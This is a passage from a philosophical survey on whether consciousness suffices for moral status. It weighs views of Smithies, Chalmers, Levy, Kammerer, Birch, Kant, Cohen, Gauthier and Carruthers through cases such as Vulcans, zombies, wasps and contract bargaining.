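Luke Roelofs proposes a view between those of Smithies and Chalmers. In the version Shepherd quotes, Roelofs argues that a being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests, that its interests must be able to motivate it, and that the relevant sort of motivation requires consciousness. Roelofs concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. Pleasures and pains count as such states, and so may an unemotional judgment that something is worth doing. On this view, Vulcans have moral status and the blob doesn't.

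Smithies thinks it is a mistake to make motivation the test. He cites the philosopher David Lewis's imagined madman, whose pain doesn't move him to do anything about it but is surely still bad for him. Roelofs can reply that a state counts as motivating if it presents its subject with a reason to act, whether or not the subject acts. This reply makes Roelofs's view more plausible but also brings it close to Smithies's. The two would then disagree mainly about whether a judgment without any feeling can present someone with a reason.

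Chalmers prefers Roelofs's view to Smithies's but worries that it still excludes too many beings. He imagines "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or motivation to act. He says that killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

Chalmers considers the reply that a pure thinker must at least want to think. If so, it has some motivation, and Roelofs's view covers it. To be a counterexample to that view, the pure thinker would have to think without wanting to, simply because it is disposed to, and Chalmers admits it isn't clear that such a being is possible. Much of the example's appeal also seems to depend on not specifying whether the thinker wants to think. It is natural to picture a mathematician absorbed in a proof who would rather finish it. Without even that preference,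 killing the thinker is more like interrupting a calculation, and it is less obvious that doing so wrongs anyone.

Chalmers is less sure about the blob that merely experiences brightness. If it turns out to have no moral status, he would fall back on the view that a being has moral status if it has conscious feeling, thought or agency. Smithies's Blob would still qualify, because it can think "That is red."

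Shepherd raises a problem for distinguishing the blob from the Vulcan on the grounds that Vulcans have a richer mental life. An experience of slight brightness seems worthless. If adding the rest of vision, then hearing, then touch contributes nothing of worth by itself, it isn't clear why the total should be worth something. Shepherd imagines a piece of laboratory-grown brain tissue, connected to simple eyes, that has vivid and varied visual experiences and does nothing else. It might be interesting, even beautiful in a way, but it doesn't seem to have a welfare. Chalmers can answer that thought and agency are different in kind from more sensation. That may be true, but then the difference depends on thought and agency rather than on consciousness as such.

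The position Chalmers finds "at least somewhat attractive" has two levels. Consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full moral status. He says that neither claim is obvious. This is how five beings fare on his view and the other two:

| Being | Pleasure or displeasure required (Smithies's view) | Motivating experience required (Roelofs's view) | Any experience enough (Chalmers's two-level view) |
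|---|---|---|---|
| Blob that experiences only brightness | No moral status | No moral status | Partial |
| Pure thinker with no wish to think | No moral status | No moral status | Full |
| Vulcan | No moral status | Moral status | Full |
| Dog | Moral status | Moral status | Partial, or full if dogs have conscious thoughts |
| Human | Moral status | Moral status | Full |

The entry for dogs is awkward for Chalmers. He notes that evidence of conscious thought in animals might challenge the second level of his view, and that he might then have to add conditions for full moral status.

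### If everything is conscious

If panpsychism is true, most things are presumably more like blobs than like Vulcans, so blobs are worth considering even if they seem far-fetched. Panpsychism also suggests a quick argument that consciousness isn't sufficient for moral status, since gravel would be conscious but have no moral status.

The argument is valid, but someone who rejects panpsychism can ignore it. Even a panpsychist should hesitate over the premise about gravel. Most people are sure that gravel has no moral status largely because they are sure it has no experiences. Someone who came to believe that it does have experiences would need a reason to think those experiences don't matter. The most likely reason is that nothing pleases or bothers gravel, which is Smithies's argument about the blob again. Panpsychism therefore gives little independent support to the denial of sufficiency.

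The view that experience alone gives a being some moral status is harder to accept if every pebble or particle has experiences. Granting partial moral status to a single being that experiences but neither feels nor wants would change very little. Granting it to every pebble or particle would mean either that their interests add up to something enormous or that nobody could ever do anything about their moral status. The second option is easier to accept, but moral status of that kind would give nobody a reason to act differently.

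### Minds with something missing

Chalmers knows of no human being who is a Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, comes close to meeting half the definition. She also seems to have little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences. Nobody would conclude that she matters less than other people. So Bentham's question, whether a being can suffer, can't be the whole test if taken literally. Her case is not a problem for Smithies's view, because she can feel pleasure.

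Many descriptions of anhedonia, which often accompanies major depression, stress a reduced ability to feel pleasure, although some put more weight on reduced motivation. People with anhedonia aren't Vulcans either, because, as Smithies points out, such disorders diminish the capacity for pleasure or displeasure without removing it. Our concern for depressed people therefore isn't fair evidence about beings who never had that capacity. Someone may be indifferent to her own recovery and still be better off if she recovers. Smithies can accept this as long as the person keeps some disposition to feel pleasure, however faint. Neither anhedonia nor the previous condition shows that a person could lose both pleasure and displeasure and still pursue a career in science.

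This possibility may matter more in practice for artificial minds. Chalmers argues that AI systems are closer to having perception and thought than to having feelings, and that some could well be conscious without having pleasant or unpleasant experiences. On Smithies's view, it wouldn't matter for such a system's own sake how people treated it, while on Chalmers's view it might have full moral status.

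He expects the dispute to matter less for animals, because the capacity for pleasure and pain seems to be among the oldest forms of consciousness. Any conscious animal can probably feel pain, then, but whether consciousness and valence must go together is a harder question. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, discusses accounts on which valence evolved because it helped organisms survive and reproduce. On these accounts, consciousness was an adaptation only if it and valence are parts of a single trait. Otherwise it seems to be a by-product. Biologists and philosophers haven't settled how to tell one trait from two in such cases, so evolutionary theory doesn't yet rule out an animal that has one without the other.

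Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, doubts that there could be Vulcans who behave much as people do, but takes the idea more seriously for animals with simple nervous systems. For a time he wondered whether insects were like this, because flying well seems to require some form of perceptual experience, and several reports suggested that insects didn't respond to bodily damage as an animal in pain would. The bumblebee experiment with heated feeders made him take this possibility less seriously, though he warns against extending the result to all insects. He still allows that some animal might perceive the world consciously without experiencing anything as good or bad, and that another might have good and bad experiences without conscious perception. If Smithies is right, only the second animal would have moral status.

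## Views on which experience carries little moral weight

Smithies and Chalmers disagree about which conscious beings matter, but both tie moral status closely to experience. A smaller group of philosophers think that most of what matters about a mind is something other than experience, such as what it wants or how it uses information. They have to explain why so many people give experience more weight when comparing a conscious being with one that merely behaves like it.

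### One human, five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers would save one conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies, and he is even more confident that he would save the human over a single zombie. Everything but consciousness is equal in the one-zombie case, so it tests whether consciousness matters at all. Choosing one human over five zombies suggests that a zombie's life matters much less than a human's, though it could still matter somewhat.

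Chalmers tests whether zombies have any moral status by imagining a conscious chicken on one trolley track and a whole planet of zombies on the other. Anyone who would save the chicken presumably thinks that zombies have no moral status. He finds his own intuitions quite unclear, but says that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken. He also allows that intelligence, rationality and agency might give a being some moral status even if it has no experience.

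None of these cases includes a being that has experience and doesn't matter, so they don't help the woman with the wasps' nest.

Someone might give a human and a philosophical zombie, which is like a human but has no experience, equal moral status. She then thinks that experience adds nothing to the moral status of a being that already has human intelligence and plans. She can still consistently think that experience would add to a wasp's moral status, because experience may give moral status to a being that lacks human intelligence and plans.

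### A brilliant career without experience

Charles Siewert and Uriah Kriegel ask people to imagine losing their own experience. In Kriegel's version, which Levy retells, God offers to make someone's life go astonishingly well, for example by having her write a book on consciousness that wins a Nobel Prize. In exchange, she will lose all experience, though her thinking will otherwise go on as before. Kriegel finds this so dismaying that he would be indifferent between accepting the offer and having God destroy him and replace him with an identical duplicate. He might accept for the sake of the people who would read the book, but he thinks writing it would add nothing to his life *for him*.

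Levy isn't sure he shares Kriegel's reaction. He says, partly in jest, that apart from pain his own experiences seem neither intense nor rich. He also doubts that everyone in history would have shared the reaction. Greeks of Homer's time are widely thought to have considered glory the greatest good a person could strive for, and they might have taken the deal for their own sakes. He concedes that such a Greek might have valued consciousness as highly as Kriegel does and valued glory even more. The example therefore doesn't show that Kriegel's reaction is mistaken, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on it.

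Robert Nozick's experience machine gives its user the experience of a wonderful life, in which achievements and caresses feel real but aren't. Most philosophers would refuse to enter it. Chalmers draws the usual lesson that two people with the same experiences can differ in welfare, for instance because one is deceived.

Levy thinks the two reactions are hard to reconcile. If the prizewinning book is worth nothing to its author without experience, and the experience is worth little without the book, it is hard to see where the extra value comes from when she has both. Kriegel suggests that achievements have a potential value that experience somehow makes actual, but he admits that this is hard to make sense of.

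Two things can be nearly worthless apart and valuable together, as a left shoe and a right shoe are for most people, so there is no contradiction here. But Kriegel still needs to explain why experience in particular should be one of the two. The philosopher Gwen Bradford proposes that consciousness unites a person with her achievement by bringing it into her experience. Levy asks why uniting them has to involve experience, when a mind could connect a person with her achievements just by making information about them available to her.

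Of these cases, only the experience machine bears on whether experience is *enough* for anything. It suggests that experience isn't enough for a very good life, but not that it isn't enough for moral status. If the machine malfunctioned and its user felt agony in a simulated fire, nobody would think her agony didn't matter because the fire wasn't real.

### What the feeling adds

Levy's larger complaint depends on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available to the whole person for uses such as reasoning, speaking and deciding what to do. Phenomenal consciousness is a separate matter of whether having the information feels like something. Levy argues that philosophers who base dignity or respect on phenomenal consciousness keep appealing to features that access consciousness has too.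 In his view, they therefore beg the question by assuming that the feeling is what matters morally.

Diane O'Leary and Kriegel appeal to privacy in arguing that experience matters morally. Only the patient can have her experiences, and O'Leary thinks this is part of why doctors owe her respect. Levy replies that nobody else can find out he is thinking about giraffes unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't learn whether they do. The prisoner would surely be better off if he were aware that they were flourishing. But this compares a man who has information with one who lacks it. To find out what experience contributes, one would have to compare two prisoners who both know about their children, only one of whom has any experience.

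Siewert claims that people make their words their own by experiencing their endorsement of them. Levy answers with a hypothetical man, Donald, whose experience comes and goes while the rest of his mind works normally. Donald makes a string of racist remarks, which is in character for him. Levy argues that it would be absurd to hold him responsible for some of these remarks and excuse the others just because his experience lapsed during them.

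These replies seem right about privacy, knowledge and responsibility, but they don't carry over easily to pain. Levy himself says that pain seems bad at least largely because of how it feels. Someone defending a wasp can rely on the difference between a wasp that feels pain and one that avoids damage without feeling any, which is where feeling seems to matter most. She doesn't need to claim that the wasp has dignity or private authority over its body.

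Kriegel also imagines a planet of intelligent robots that have no conscious experience, and asks whether it would be wrong to dissect a robot child while its mother pleads on its behalf. He thinks only someone "seriously confused" would say yes. Levy thinks nobody is entitled to be that confident, and suspects the dissection would wrong the child and its mother as much, or almost as much, as if they were human.

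If Levy is right about the robots, consciousness is not *needed* for moral status. This is easy to confuse with the claim that consciousness is not *enough* for moral status, because both make consciousness sound less important. Showing that it is not enough would require finding a conscious being to whom nobody owes anything.

### Mice in the grain store

Siewert, Kriegel and O'Leary think that phenomenal consciousness makes each person irreplaceable or inviolable, so that others may not sacrifice her merely because doing so would produce more good. Levy objects that mice are almost certainly conscious too. If consciousness alone gave this protection, nobody could permissibly set traps around a grain store, even if only a few mice would die and many more people depended on the grain. Levy thinks factory farming is unacceptable, but he also thinks that humans typically matter more than mice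 and that consciousness can't explain why.

Levy doubts that humans would rank highest if richer experience gave stronger protection. Mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-detecting cell in their eyes, while humans have three kinds for colour, and bats, platypuses and bees have senses that humans lack. Counting receptors is a poor way to measure experience, since it doesn't show what the brain does with their signals. But Levy needs to claim only that, for all anyone knows, some animals' experience is richer than ours.

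Ranking experiences by richness may also mean ranking people. Shepherd once compared a composer and a small child listening to the same piece by Debussy. The composer's training gives him a richer experience of the music, but the child's experience of play may be purer and more intense than anything he now feels, so Shepherd thought overall comparisons would rarely be appropriate. Levy objects that this argument, if it succeeds, would also prevent anyone from saying that a person's experience is worth more than a mouse's.

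Levy acknowledges that the argument works only for people who already believe that humans matter more than mice. Even for them, it counts against the claim that consciousness makes a being inviolable, which is much stronger than the claim that consciousness gives a being moral status. Bentham, who allowed killing animals but not tormenting them, could have set the traps if they killed quickly, without denying that the mice's pain matters for their own sake.

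Levy allows that consciousness may be sufficient for some moral value, however little it contributes, which concedes most of what Bentham would want. He suggests at one point that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient, but he never describes a conscious being without moral value. He also remarks that an animal may suffer more than a person would from the same painful treatment, because it can't understand that the pain will soon be over. His position would allow the woman at the back door to value her child's life far above a wasp's, but it gives her no reason to ignore the wasp's pain.

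### If the mind is material

François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), attacks the importance of consciousness more directly, using "sentience" for consciousness in general. He argues that consciousness is probably not special enough to justify a sharp moral contrast between the beings that have it and the beings that lack it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind is nothing over and above ordinary material processes.
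2. Phenomenal consciousness doesn't seem to be a material process when people introspect.
3. So either it doesn't exist and only seems to (strong illusionism), or it exists but is quite different from how it seems (weak illusionism).
4. If it doesn't exist, it can't give anyone moral status.
5. If it exists but is different from how it seems, then for some animals there is no fact about whether they have it.
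6. If it is different from how it seems, people also lose their main reason for thinking that it has a special value.
7. So consciousness is probably not especially significant.

Kammerer doesn't defend materialism in the paper. He invites readers who reject it to treat the rest as an account of what would follow if it were true.

*Defending Sentientism*, a preprint that argues for the moral importance of sentience, points out that illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett don't deny that suffering exists, only that it is what philosophers usually take it to be. Strong illusionism therefore supports Kammerer's conclusion less directly than it may seem to. Kammerer agrees that something real goes on in people who believe they are having experiences, but he thinks the worries about missing facts and lost reasons apply to this process too, whatever it is called.

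Kammerer's more original contribution is the worry about lost reasons. People have often been confident about morality and wrong. Most ancient Greeks, for instance, apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery. The belief that pain is bad has seemed safe from this sort of error, because anyone in pain can attend to it and find that it is bad. But Kammerer argues that if introspection misleads people about what pain is, they should trust it less about pain's value. Suppose pain turns out to be a pattern of brain activity. Nobody would think the pattern terrible from reading a description of it. People were sure it was terrible only because of how it seemed from the inside, and on this view it isn't as it seemed. If he is right, the argument also weakens Nagel's reply to the man in the burns ward, which relies on people knowing from their own case how awful pain is.

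Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, gives no reason to think introspection is unreliable about whether consciousness matters. A source can be wrong about one thing and right about another, as when someone watching a sunset wrongly thinks the sun is moving but correctly expects it to be dark soon.

Kammerer had anticipated this kind of reply. He said that anyone who accepts that introspection misleads people about consciousness must give a reason for still trusting it about value. He also thinks that people know pain is bad by reasoning from their concept of pain, so if nothing real fits the concept, the conclusion doesn't apply to anything real. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), his answer to Dung, Kammerer stands by his original argument and claims to find three flaws in Dung's defence.

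Dung and Kammerer disagree about whether the badness of pain depends on the features of it that materialists reject. It doesn't seem to. A man with a kidney stone doesn't infer that his pain is bad from a belief that it can't be reduced to anything physical. If he became a materialist, he would have just as much reason to ask for morphine. This favours Dung, though Kammerer could say that the man's reason comes from his desire for the pain to stop.

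Kammerer suggests replacing an ethics based on consciousness with one based on desire. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop, and people can define wanting by what it does, without relying on introspection. He prefers many degrees of moral importance to a single dividing line, since on some views even bacteria value things in a rudimentary way. If only desires mattered, a conscious being that wanted nothing would have no moral status. Wasps would very likely still have it, because a wasp struggling to get away from something hot behaves very much as if it wants to escape.

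### Animals that are neither conscious nor unconscious

In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) considers the worry that there may be no fact about whether some animals are conscious. Unlike Kammerer, he wants to keep the link between consciousness and ethics. He holds that interests that register in a being's experience deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. He doesn't think treating some outcomes as better than others is enough to make a being's interests matter, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a program that learns from rewards, does this too. People usually assume that the program feels nothing, and its interests don't seem to matter.

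His argument concerns materialists who think that consciousness is a physical property but that nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept. They reject much of what people ordinarily believe about consciousness, such as that it is irreducible, so they can't use those beliefs to explain what the word "consciousness" refers to. They have to say that the word refers to whatever physical property people are tracking when they notice their own experiences.

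David Papineau argued in 2002 that when people use the word "conscious", they are tracking at least two properties. One is a function, such as broadcasting information widely through the brain, and the other is the mechanism of nerve cells that performs this function in humans. The two always occur together in people, and nothing in how people use the word picks out one over the other. But Birch thinks that in mammals the mechanism depends on the neocortex, which birds, fish, octopuses and insects don't have. If some of these animals perform the same function by other means, they are conscious in one sense and not in the other. On Papineau's view, more research wouldn't settle which sense is correct, because no fact makes either one correct.

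Birch borrows an analogy from Peter Carruthers to explain why. A man often calls a place "that sort of neighbourhood", and where he lives, every such neighbourhood is both prosperous and nearly free of guns. If he visits a country where some prosperous neighbourhoods have plenty of guns, his friends can find out what he meant by showing him a few streets. This test doesn't work for consciousness, because nobody can try out a wasp's mental states and report whether they are that sort of thing.

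Most words have a few borderline cases, and ethics could probably cope with a few borderline species. But this argument leaves a very large share of the animal kingdom in doubt, and Birch finds every way of dealing with that troubling. If each person may decide whether to treat such animals as conscious, so long as she sticks to her decision, the treatment of countless animals depends on an arbitrary choice. Another option is for everyone to treat them as conscious wherever they might suffer, but if someone could save only one of two beings from torture, it would seem to matter that only one was definitely conscious.

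A rule that puts definitely conscious beings first could also rank humans below birds. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to reason about ethics. Its philosophers could take the mechanism in their own brains as the standard for definite consciousness, which humans would then fail to meet.

Dung replies that physicalists have to accept only moderate indeterminacy, which he thinks is compatible with consciousness playing a part in moral status. If he is wrong and Papineau is right, then when the woman with the wasps' nest granted that wasps feel pain, she was choosing one of two permissible ways to use a word, though she thought she was accepting a fact about wasps. It would be strange if what she owed the wasps depended on that choice, which is a good reason to look for a better test of moral status, as Kammerer does. But this doesn't show that a conscious being can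 lack moral status. Every conscious being might still have moral status, if whenever there is no fact about whether a being is conscious, there is also no fact about whether it has moral status.

### Whether moral status comes first

Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, argues that having moral status is part of what makes a being conscious. Most philosophers who connect the two think instead that beings have moral status because they are conscious. If Gough is right, consciousness is sufficient for moral status. He doesn't think it is necessary, since he believes that people in comas have moral status.

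Gough's evidence comes from the dispute about whether fish feel pain. The two sides largely agree about how fish behave. An injured fish avoids further damage, changes its behaviour for a long time afterwards and responds to painkillers. The two sides disagree about how much like a human a fish must be before this counts as pain. Some researchers say their criteria reflect pain's function, which is to avoid damage. Gough points out that one criterion is whether a fish will accept a significant disadvantage to get a painkiller, even though the painkiller does nothing to protect it from damage. He thinks the researchers are implicitly looking for the features that would matter morally.

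Gough compares consciousness to teapots to explain how morality could enter into a question about minds. An object is a teapot because of features like its shape and heat resistance, but how people make tea determines which shapes count. In the same way, moral facts might determine which physical features count as consciousness. He adds that if moral facts have sharp boundaries, they could give consciousness a sharp boundary. That would help with Birch's problem, though some philosophers think that moral concepts are vague too.

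A simpler explanation of the fish research is that pain feels bad, so researchers who want to know whether fish feel pain look for signs that something feels bad to them. One such sign is a fish giving up something it wants to get a painkiller, and a researcher can recognise this without any opinion about what people owe to fish.

Zombies are a difficulty for Gough because they are so like people that it is hard to see why lacking consciousness should deprive them of moral status. He replies that readers of the thought experiment are simply told not to empathize with the zombie. They can imagine withholding empathy, but he doesn't think a being so like a person could fail to deserve it. He also considers a being that perceives the world but has no interests and feels nothing good or bad. He says it has moral status, since any pain it came to feel would matter, but that no one has obligations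 to it as things are. Consciousness can therefore remain sufficient for moral status on his view, because a being can have that status without others owing it anything.

If Gough is right, the woman can't consistently grant that wasps feel pain and deny that they have moral status. But she could deny that they feel pain, because on his view, anyone convinced that wasps have no moral status would have a reason to conclude that they aren't conscious.

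## Moral claims that rest on agreement, agency or membership

The woman with the wasps' nest can accept that the wasps suffer, and that suffering is bad for them, and still say she owes them nothing if she holds that moral claims come from something other than experience. Some philosophers base moral claims on the ability to act on principle, or on an agreement that benefits everyone who joins it. Others base them on membership of a group, such as the human species. Most of these philosophers still condemn cruelty to animals, but many deny that the cruelty wrongs the animal.

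### Kant's old dog

Immanuel Kant divided the world into persons and things. Persons can govern themselves by principles they see as binding on everyone, and he thought this gave them a worth that nobody may trade for other goods. Animals can't govern themselves this way, so he put them among the things that people may use. In his lectures on ethics, he considers a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to be useful. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge. But he says the man damages in himself the kindness he ought to show to human beings, since people who are cruel to animals also become hard towards one another.

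In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that people mistake a duty *regarding* animals for a duty *to* them. He argues that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with suffering, which we need to treat other people well, so we owe it to ourselves not to be cruel. People may kill animals, he says, but only quickly and without pain, and may make them work, but not beyond their strength. He condemns agonising experiments done merely for speculation, and thinks an old horse's long service calls for gratitude. Bentham could have accepted nearly all of these rules, but not Kant's reason for them.

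Robert Nozick later asked why cruelty to animals should lead to cruelty to people if it isn't wrong in itself. Someone who knows the difference between a dog and a person could keep that difference in mind when dealing with people. He also asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives.

A Kantian can answer that a dog's yelp resembles a human cry, so a habit of ignoring yelps could weaken a person's response to human cries, whatever the dog's moral status. That may well be true, but it makes the duty depend on human psychology, and it gives little protection to animals whose suffering looks nothing like ours. For example, spraying a wasps' nest probably doesn't make anyone less kind to other people.

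### Cohen on who can hold a right

In the 1980s the same idea about moral capacity entered the dispute over animal experiments. Tom Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, called for abolishing all use of animals in science. The philosopher Carl Cohen (1986), in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, argued that animals have no rights for an experiment to violate. He defines a right as a claim, or potential claim, that one party may exercise against another. Such claims, he says, arise only in a community whose members can grasp a moral rule and hold themselves to it when it goes against their own interests, which he thinks humans can do and animals can't. In his view, it makes no sense to ask whether a baby zebra has a right not to be eaten by a lion.

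Cohen's zebra is a poor example, because it shows only that lions have no duties. A human baby has no claim against a lion either, but she has claims against her babysitter. Cohen needs a reason to think that a being who can't make or answer moral claims can't have any, and he mostly just asserts this.

Some philosophers also dispute what Cohen says about animals. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, describes a dog that wove through traffic on a Chilean highway to drag an injured dog to safety. Mark Rowlands thinks such an animal can act for a moral reason, the other's distress, even if it cannot examine its motives and so is not responsible for what it does. Delon doubts that this middle position is stable, and argues that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many writers on the subject claim. Cohen could accept Rowlands's description of the dog, because he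 requires members of the moral community to apply general rules to particular cases, and nothing in the story suggests that the dog did that.

Cohen grants animals more than Kant does. He says that his dog has no right to daily exercise and veterinary care, but that he is obliged to provide them, just as he may be obliged to pay his son's college fees though his son has no right to the money. He speaks of the decency and concern that people "owe" to other sentient creatures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* separates indirect theories, on which harming an animal is wrong only because of its effect on human morality, from direct but unequal theories, on which an animal's sentience is reason enough not to harm it but the animal has a lower status than humans. Kant's theory is indirect, while Cohen's seems to be direct but unequal. Cohen would probably let the woman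 destroy the nest, but his argument doesn't show that she owes the wasps nothing.

### Bargaining for advantage

Contract views try to explain why moral claims should belong to those who can honour them. They treat moral rules as terms that agents accept because each gains from the others' restraint, or because each could justify the terms to the others. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* calls the first, prudential version contractarianism and traces it to Thomas Hobbes. The second version, contractualism, goes back to Kant, and its best-known recent defender is Thomas Scanlon.

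David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the standard modern work of contractarianism. Moore explains in *Gauthier Contractarian Morality* that Gauthier starts with a rational, self-interested agent and tries to derive morality from rational choice without assuming any morality. His bargainers know who they are and what they own. Each agrees to cooperate only if it would leave her better off than acting alone. She then keeps her word even when she could gain by cheating, because people who can recognise a cheat will refuse to deal with one.

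Suppose that Ann, farming alone, harvests 10 sacks of grain and Ben harvests 6. If they dig an irrigation ditch together, they harvest 28, which is 12 more than they would separately. Each could hope to gain at most those 12 sacks. Gauthier looks at what fraction of that possible gain each person concedes, and picks the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. If Ann took 8 of the extra sacks and Ben took 4, Ben would concede 8 out of 12, or two thirds. If they take 6 each, both concede half, and any other division would make one of them concede more. Ann ends up with 16 sacks and Ben with 12.

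Cal can't work, so he harvests nothing alone, and if he joins Ann and Ben, the joint harvest is still 28 sacks. If he got 2 of them, Ann and Ben would have only 26 to divide, so at least one of them would do better by leaving him out. However hungry he is, the most he can gain without making the others worse off than they would be without him is 28 minus 28, or zero.

If Cal could save 3 sacks by scaring off birds, the others would have a reason to give him part of the 3. If he threatened to burn 4 sacks, they would also have a reason to give him up to 4 not to. Gauthier rules out profiting from such a threat with a condition he adapts from John Locke, that nobody may come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence.

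A wasp is in much the same position. It can harm the woman by stinging her and help her by killing caterpillars, but no promise of hers will change whether it does either, so she has nothing to gain from promising it anything.

Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism* that animals' inability to sign contracts can't be why contract views exclude them, since Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody signs it. Experience is neither sufficient nor necessary for inclusion in this agreement. Cal might be a fluent negotiator and still get nothing, and by the same reasoning a trading company would be well worth bargaining with even though it feels nothing.

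Gauthier accepts that animals, and people with severe congenital disabilities, fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Andrew Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, thinks Gauthier concedes too much, and that contractarianism can give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. One way to give them standing is through the bargainers' affections. If Ann is fond of Cal, she can make feeding him one of her terms, but his food then depends on someone with grain continuing to want him fed.

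Most people will think that Ann and Ben ought to feed Cal anyway. A contractarian can reply that feeding Cal is a matter of charity, not justice, however highly people value it. Rawls likewise left compassion for animals outside his theory of justice. The reply is consistent, but it limits the theory to justice. If Ann and Ben do wrong by letting Cal starve, then mutual advantage accounts for at most part of morality, and the woman can't use it to show that she owes the wasps nothing at all.

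### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Peter Carruthers argues for a contract that protects Cal but excludes animals, in a 1992 book, *The Animals Issue*, and in a later essay of the same name, published in 2012 as *Against the Moral Standing of Animals*. In the essay he assumes that most animals have conscious feelings much like ours, and that even bees and jumping spiders have beliefs and desires. (On his own theory of consciousness, most species probably lack conscious experience, but he thinks this makes no important difference here.) He still concludes that animals' suffering makes no direct moral claim on anyone.

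Carruthers says that animals lack rational agency. A rational agent, in his sense, can govern its behaviour by universal rules such as "Don't tell lies" and can think about what would happen if most members of a community adopted them. He argues that only rational agents take part in making moral rules, and he considers two accounts of how they do so.

On John Rawls's account, self-interested agents choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, sex, wealth or place in society. Since anyone might turn out to be weak, they choose rules that protect the weak. On Scanlon's account, the agents know who they are, but they all want to reach an unforced agreement, and each may veto a rule only if it is reasonable to do so. Women will reject a rule that favours men, and rational Martians will reject a rule that excludes them. But none of the agents is a nonhuman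 animal, so none has that kind of reason to reject a rule that gives animals no protection.

Many of the people agreeing on the rules love animals and might object on the animals' behalf. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers answers that people can't reasonably reject a rule just because it conflicts with something they care about. Others care just as deeply about dress, sexual conduct and the worship of their god, and if everyone could veto whatever offended them, no rules would be left. In his view, people can reasonably reject only rules that give no weight to their interests in general or that expose their lives to interference at others' whim.

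Regan asked why Rawls's agents, who don't know their sex or social position, should know their species. If they didn't, they would protect animals in case they turned out to be animals themselves. Carruthers replies that, on Rawls's view, human beings construct morality so that they can live together, and that an agreement made in ignorance of species would no longer explain where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. In the later essay he adds that the veil of ignorance hides only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, and that most people don't think species is irrelevant.

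The appeal to what most people think is weak, because in the past most people didn't think race was irrelevant either. Carruthers does better with Scanlon's version, where women and members of other races can speak up for themselves. But this explains only why the agents who take part in the agreement get protection. The organisation Animal Ethics asks whether principles that rational agents adopt must apply only to rational agents, and there seems to be no general reason why they must. For example, drivers could agree on a speed limit that protects toddlers.

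Carruthers answers that the drivers would need a motive. He doesn't let the parties use any moral beliefs, because he wants to explain morality without presupposing it or postulating anything that science couldn't accept. If they can't assume that an animal's pain matters, they have no reason to accept burdens for its sake. Anyone whom Nagel persuaded that agony is bad whoever has it will think Carruthers has made the parties ignore something they knew. So the argument is unlikely to persuade people who already think that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, but it shows how someone without that belief could still have a fairly complete morality.

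### Infants and people with severe impairments

Newborn babies can't govern themselves by universal rules, and some people with very severe cognitive impairments will never be able to. If moral claims belong only to rational agents, these human beings have none, and someone who used them in painful experiments would wrong nobody except perhaps their relatives. Almost everyone finds this appalling. But if babies have claims because they can suffer, or because their lives can go well or badly, then many animals seem to have claims for the same reason.

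Infants are the easier case, since most of them will become rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* focuses on people whose disability, present since birth or early life, prevents them from developing capacities such as practical reasoning. It defines this category without assuming that any particular person belongs to it. Eva Kittay thinks there is no reason to suppose that anyone does, while McMahan thinks it very likely that some people do, because a fetus's or infant's brain can stop developing at any stage. Some disability scholars find comparisons between these people and animals offensive as well as unnecessary. Philosophers who make the comparisons point out that scientists use many primates in painful and often lethal experiments for human benefit. But scientists may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in harmful research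 unless, among other conditions, she is likely to benefit from it, even if she understands it no better than a primate would.

Cohen replies that critics treat moral capacity as a test for each individual human, when "the issue is one of kind". He argues that humans are the kind of being that makes moral choices, and that a disabled human is still of that kind. In *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, Nobis (2004) objects that by this reasoning a student could fail every test and still pass the class because her classmates were passing. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum add that every human belongs to many kinds, including primates, mammals and vertebrates, and that counting only the species is arbitrary.

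Cohen is right that the inability to reason is a misfortune for a human being and not for a dog, and the human's species seems to be part of the explanation. But a misfortune is a reason to help someone who already matters, and it doesn't explain why she matters. Cohen also says that disabled humans "retain" something that animals never had, but "retain" is an odd word to use about someone who never had the capacity to reason.

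Shelly Kagan keeps much of Cohen's idea but applies it to the individual. Someone left without self-awareness and reason by a brain injury at birth isn't a person in the philosophical sense, and may have no prospect of becoming one, but she could have been one without the injury. Kagan suggests that this gives her a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, though not necessarily the status of an actual person. A wasp couldn't have been a person, so its status isn't raised in this way.

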